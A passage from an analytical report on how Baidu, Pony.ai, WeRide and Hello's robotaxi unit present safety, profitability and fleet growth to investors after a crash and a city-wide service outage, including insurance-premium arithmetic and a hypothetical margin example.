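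Global Times' *WeRide, Pony.ai, based in Chinese mainland, now included in Hong Kong Stock* (2026) reported that in June the Shenzhen Stock Exchange also added both companies to Hong Kong Stock Connect, which lets eligible investors in mainland China buy Hong Kong shares. If this affected the share prices, it should have raised them, which is another reason a simple comparison of prices before and after July could mislead.

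The portal's article on Pony.ai lists five risks for investors:

- The company is still spending cash quickly, with an outflow of $78 million in the third quarter after capital spending.
- It hasn't disclosed whether each car makes money.
- Its financial investments, which lost $77 million in the quarter, could lose more.
- The average number of shares grew by 12.8% in a year, which dilutes existing holdings.
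- It needs another 732 robotaxis in the fourth quarter to reach its target of 3,500.

None of these is about crashes, outages or permits. The list is one news desk's judgement, not a survey of shareholders, but the portal that published it had covered the outage, which happened less than eight months earlier.

### What the companies told investors

Companies choose which achievements to put first in their results, and that choice shows what they think investors want to hear. For the last quarter of 2025, Baidu reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides, a peak of more than 300,000 rides in a week and service in 26 cities, according to Hu. 杨's summary of Baidu's results for the third quarter of 2026 lists 30 cities, 34 million kilometres and a 170% rise in driverless orders in Shenzhen over the previous quarter. The summary also includes a doubled fleet in Dubai, road tests in London and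 two awards, one of them for customer service.

杨 gives no ride total for the quarter. If Baidu left it out of its results, it may have done so because the number no longer looked impressive. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan had stopped for four months and only partly resumed, and the company's published totals suggest that its cars were covering less distance each month than over the winter. Dropping the figure would shift the focus away from ride volume, but Baidu did not replace it with a measure of safety.

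Pony.ai's priorities hardly changed during the freeze. For the second quarter of 2026, Pony AI (2026) listed robotaxi revenue growth of 691.2% first and "rapid fleet scaling" second. For the third quarter, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) again begins with robotaxi revenue, up 165.4%, and a fleet of 2,768 cars. It then lists a connected service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou, which relies on a permit from April 2026, and a driverless trial for invited passengers in Zagreb. The last highlight is that the company's safety record had reduced its insurance costs.

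WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) opens with total revenue, profit margins and growth abroad. Its robotaxi highlights are quarterly revenue above 100 million yuan for the first time, a fleet of more than 2,300 cars and a Spanish permit. The company also said its Guangzhou service now had positive "unit economics", meaning that a car earns more than it costs to run. Its cars in China averaged 21 orders a day each. Chief financial officer Jennifer Li described regulators' trust, built up over years, as a long-term advantage that competitors would find hard to copy. Her remark was the closest the company's main messages came to safety, and it was about access to markets.

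| | Safety claim in late 2025 | Safety claim for the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | "Outstanding" record, no number of crashes | Excellent record, no number of crashes |
| Pony.ai | 60 million km without a major accident; insurance at half the cost of a taxi's | Insurance per car down 19%, to about 40% of the cost of a taxi's |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 days of safe operation | None among the highlights |

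No company added to its highlights a measure that would have reflected the Zhuzhou crash or the Wuhan outage, such as injuries per kilometre or rescue times.

Analysts' questions would be better evidence of investors' priorities, because companies don't choose them. Pony.ai took questions on a call the day it released its results. The portal's reports on Pony.ai and WeRide don't mention any questions about safety, but they barely describe the calls, so analysts may well have asked some.

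### Is a lower insurance premium a safety measure?

Pony.ai's insurance figure deserves more attention than the other claims because it depends on an outside insurer, which loses money if it underestimates how often the cars crash. The two numbers Pony.ai gave are also consistent with each other. If a robotaxi's premium was half of a taxi's in 2025 and then fell by 19%, it would now be 40.5% of a taxi's, assuming taxi premiums stayed the same.

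But a premium covers the insurer's costs and profit as well as expected claims. Pony.ai could have received a discount for insuring a larger fleet, or insurers could have competed harder for its business. The figure is also per car, not per kilometre. Assuming the premium exactly followed expected claims, claims per kilometre fell by about a third if each car drove 20% further than in 2025, but stayed about the same if each drove 20% less. Pony.ai gave neither the number of claims nor the distance per car. Like Baidu's figure on insurance claims, the premium would leave out most stranded passengers.

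Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, said the company's long investment in safety and research was giving it wider market access, the ability to operate at scale and lower costs. This is a reasonable argument that investing in safety can make money. The portal's reporter treated the premium only as a cost and complained that Pony.ai still hadn't shown whether its cars were profitable.

### Hello's $100 million

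Hello's robotaxi company, Zaofu, announced its new funding on 16 September 2026. Yicai Global's *Hello Robotaxi Arm Raises USD100 Million to Build 10,000-GPU Computing Cluster* (2026) names the lead investor as a fund manager owned by Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment. Minhang Financial Investment and China Creation Ventures also invested. The round valued Zaofu at close to $3 billion, including the new money, so the investors probably received a little over 3% of the company.

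Zaofu said it would mainly spend the money on a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors, "end-to-end" AI models, which turn sensor data into driving decisions in one system, and high-quality data. Spending all $100 million on the cluster would allow only $10,000 per processor, so there can't be much left for anything else. Better models might well help a car notice pedestrians earlier. But the company did not list its control centre, rescue crews or outside safety checks among the uses for the money, and these matter when the model fails.

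Zaofu still aimed to have more than 50,000 robotaxis by 2027. It had permission to test in Guangzhou and Changzhou, and hoped to expand to Hong Kong. Changzhou administers Liyang, where Hello stopped its service after the crash. Zaofu saw China's new five-year plan as a sign that the industry was moving from small pilots to large-scale business.

Yicai Global did not mention the Zhuzhou crash. Neither did TechNode's *Hello Robotaxi raises about $100 million at nearly $3 billion valuation* (2026), a short report that cites the newspaper National Business Daily. 赵 recounted the crash in that newspaper, but the finance chief did not explain it when answering questions about safety. None of the investors is known to have commented on the crash.

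Investors may have asked about safety privately, since they usually examine a company before they buy a stake, and Hello could have shown them crash data that it has never published. But the funding round shows that a company could raise money nine months after a serious crash without publicly explaining it. No earlier valuation of Zaofu is known, so it's impossible to tell whether the crash made the stake cheaper.

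The valuation looks very high beside those of listed companies. Pony.ai had an average of 434 million shares in the third quarter, worth about $1.6 billion at the closing price of 18 November. On paper, investors in September had valued Hello's company, with just over 100 of its own HR1 robotaxis, at nearly twice as much as Pony.ai, with 2,768, was worth two months later. The comparison is rough, because Pony.ai's price had changed since September and private investors often negotiate protections that ordinary shareholders lack. The lead investor's parent is also owned by Shanghai, where Zaofu is based, and may have wanted to support a local industry as well as earn a return. Still, it is hard to explain such a price by what Hello had achieved, in safety or anything else, so the investors were mostly paying for its plans.

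### Baidu's reported turn to profit

数智研究社's July commentary on the Wuhan outage also describes a change of goals at Baidu's autonomous driving group. Managers had reportedly stopped pursuing test mileage and permit counts and now wanted a positive gross margin and a workable business model. Chief scientist Chen Jingkai, who had helped create Apollo Go, had announced their departure. Li Yuxin, a younger manager known for bringing products to market quickly, had taken over as head of the Apollo Go product.

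The commentary gives no source for the change of goals, and Baidu has not confirmed it. The change is plausible, because WeRide was also telling investors about the profitability of individual cars, and Baidu had little to gain from advertising growth in Wuhan while most of its fleet there was in storage. But Baidu was still reporting distance and the number of cities in November, so it had not publicly dropped the old measures.

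If the report is right, it supports only half of Hu's argument, because Baidu's managers would have moved away from scale but towards profit. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Safety can improve it, since fewer crashes mean lower insurance and repair bills, but it can also reduce it, since those direct costs include remote staff and rescue crews.

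A hypothetical robotaxi that earns 300 yuan a day and costs 320 yuan to run, including 60 yuan for remote staff and rescue crews, has a gross margin of −6.7%. If the operator halves those teams, the daily cost falls to 290 yuan and the margin rises to 3.3%, so the service appears to have become profitable. Passengers would hardly notice the cut on an ordinary day, but they would wait much longer for help if 100 cars stopped at once.

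Managers who looked far enough ahead might decide against the cut. It saves about 11,000 yuan per car a year. If it turned a short fault into an outage serious enough for the city to suspend the service for four months, each car would lose about 36,000 yuan in fares, more than three years' savings. Just after the Wuhan outage, Wang wrote that system-wide failures could be harder than isolated accidents for operators still seeking steady returns. A quarterly margin target would not reflect this risk until an outage happened.

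数智研究社 thought Baidu was offering investors a different story. Baidu was preparing to list its chip business, Kunlun, at a target valuation of up to $50 billion, while most of the Wuhan robotaxis stood under covers in car parks. Baidu doesn't publish Apollo Go's revenue or profit, so outsiders can't tell whether the service's margin has improved or whether it saved money on the staff who help stranded passengers.
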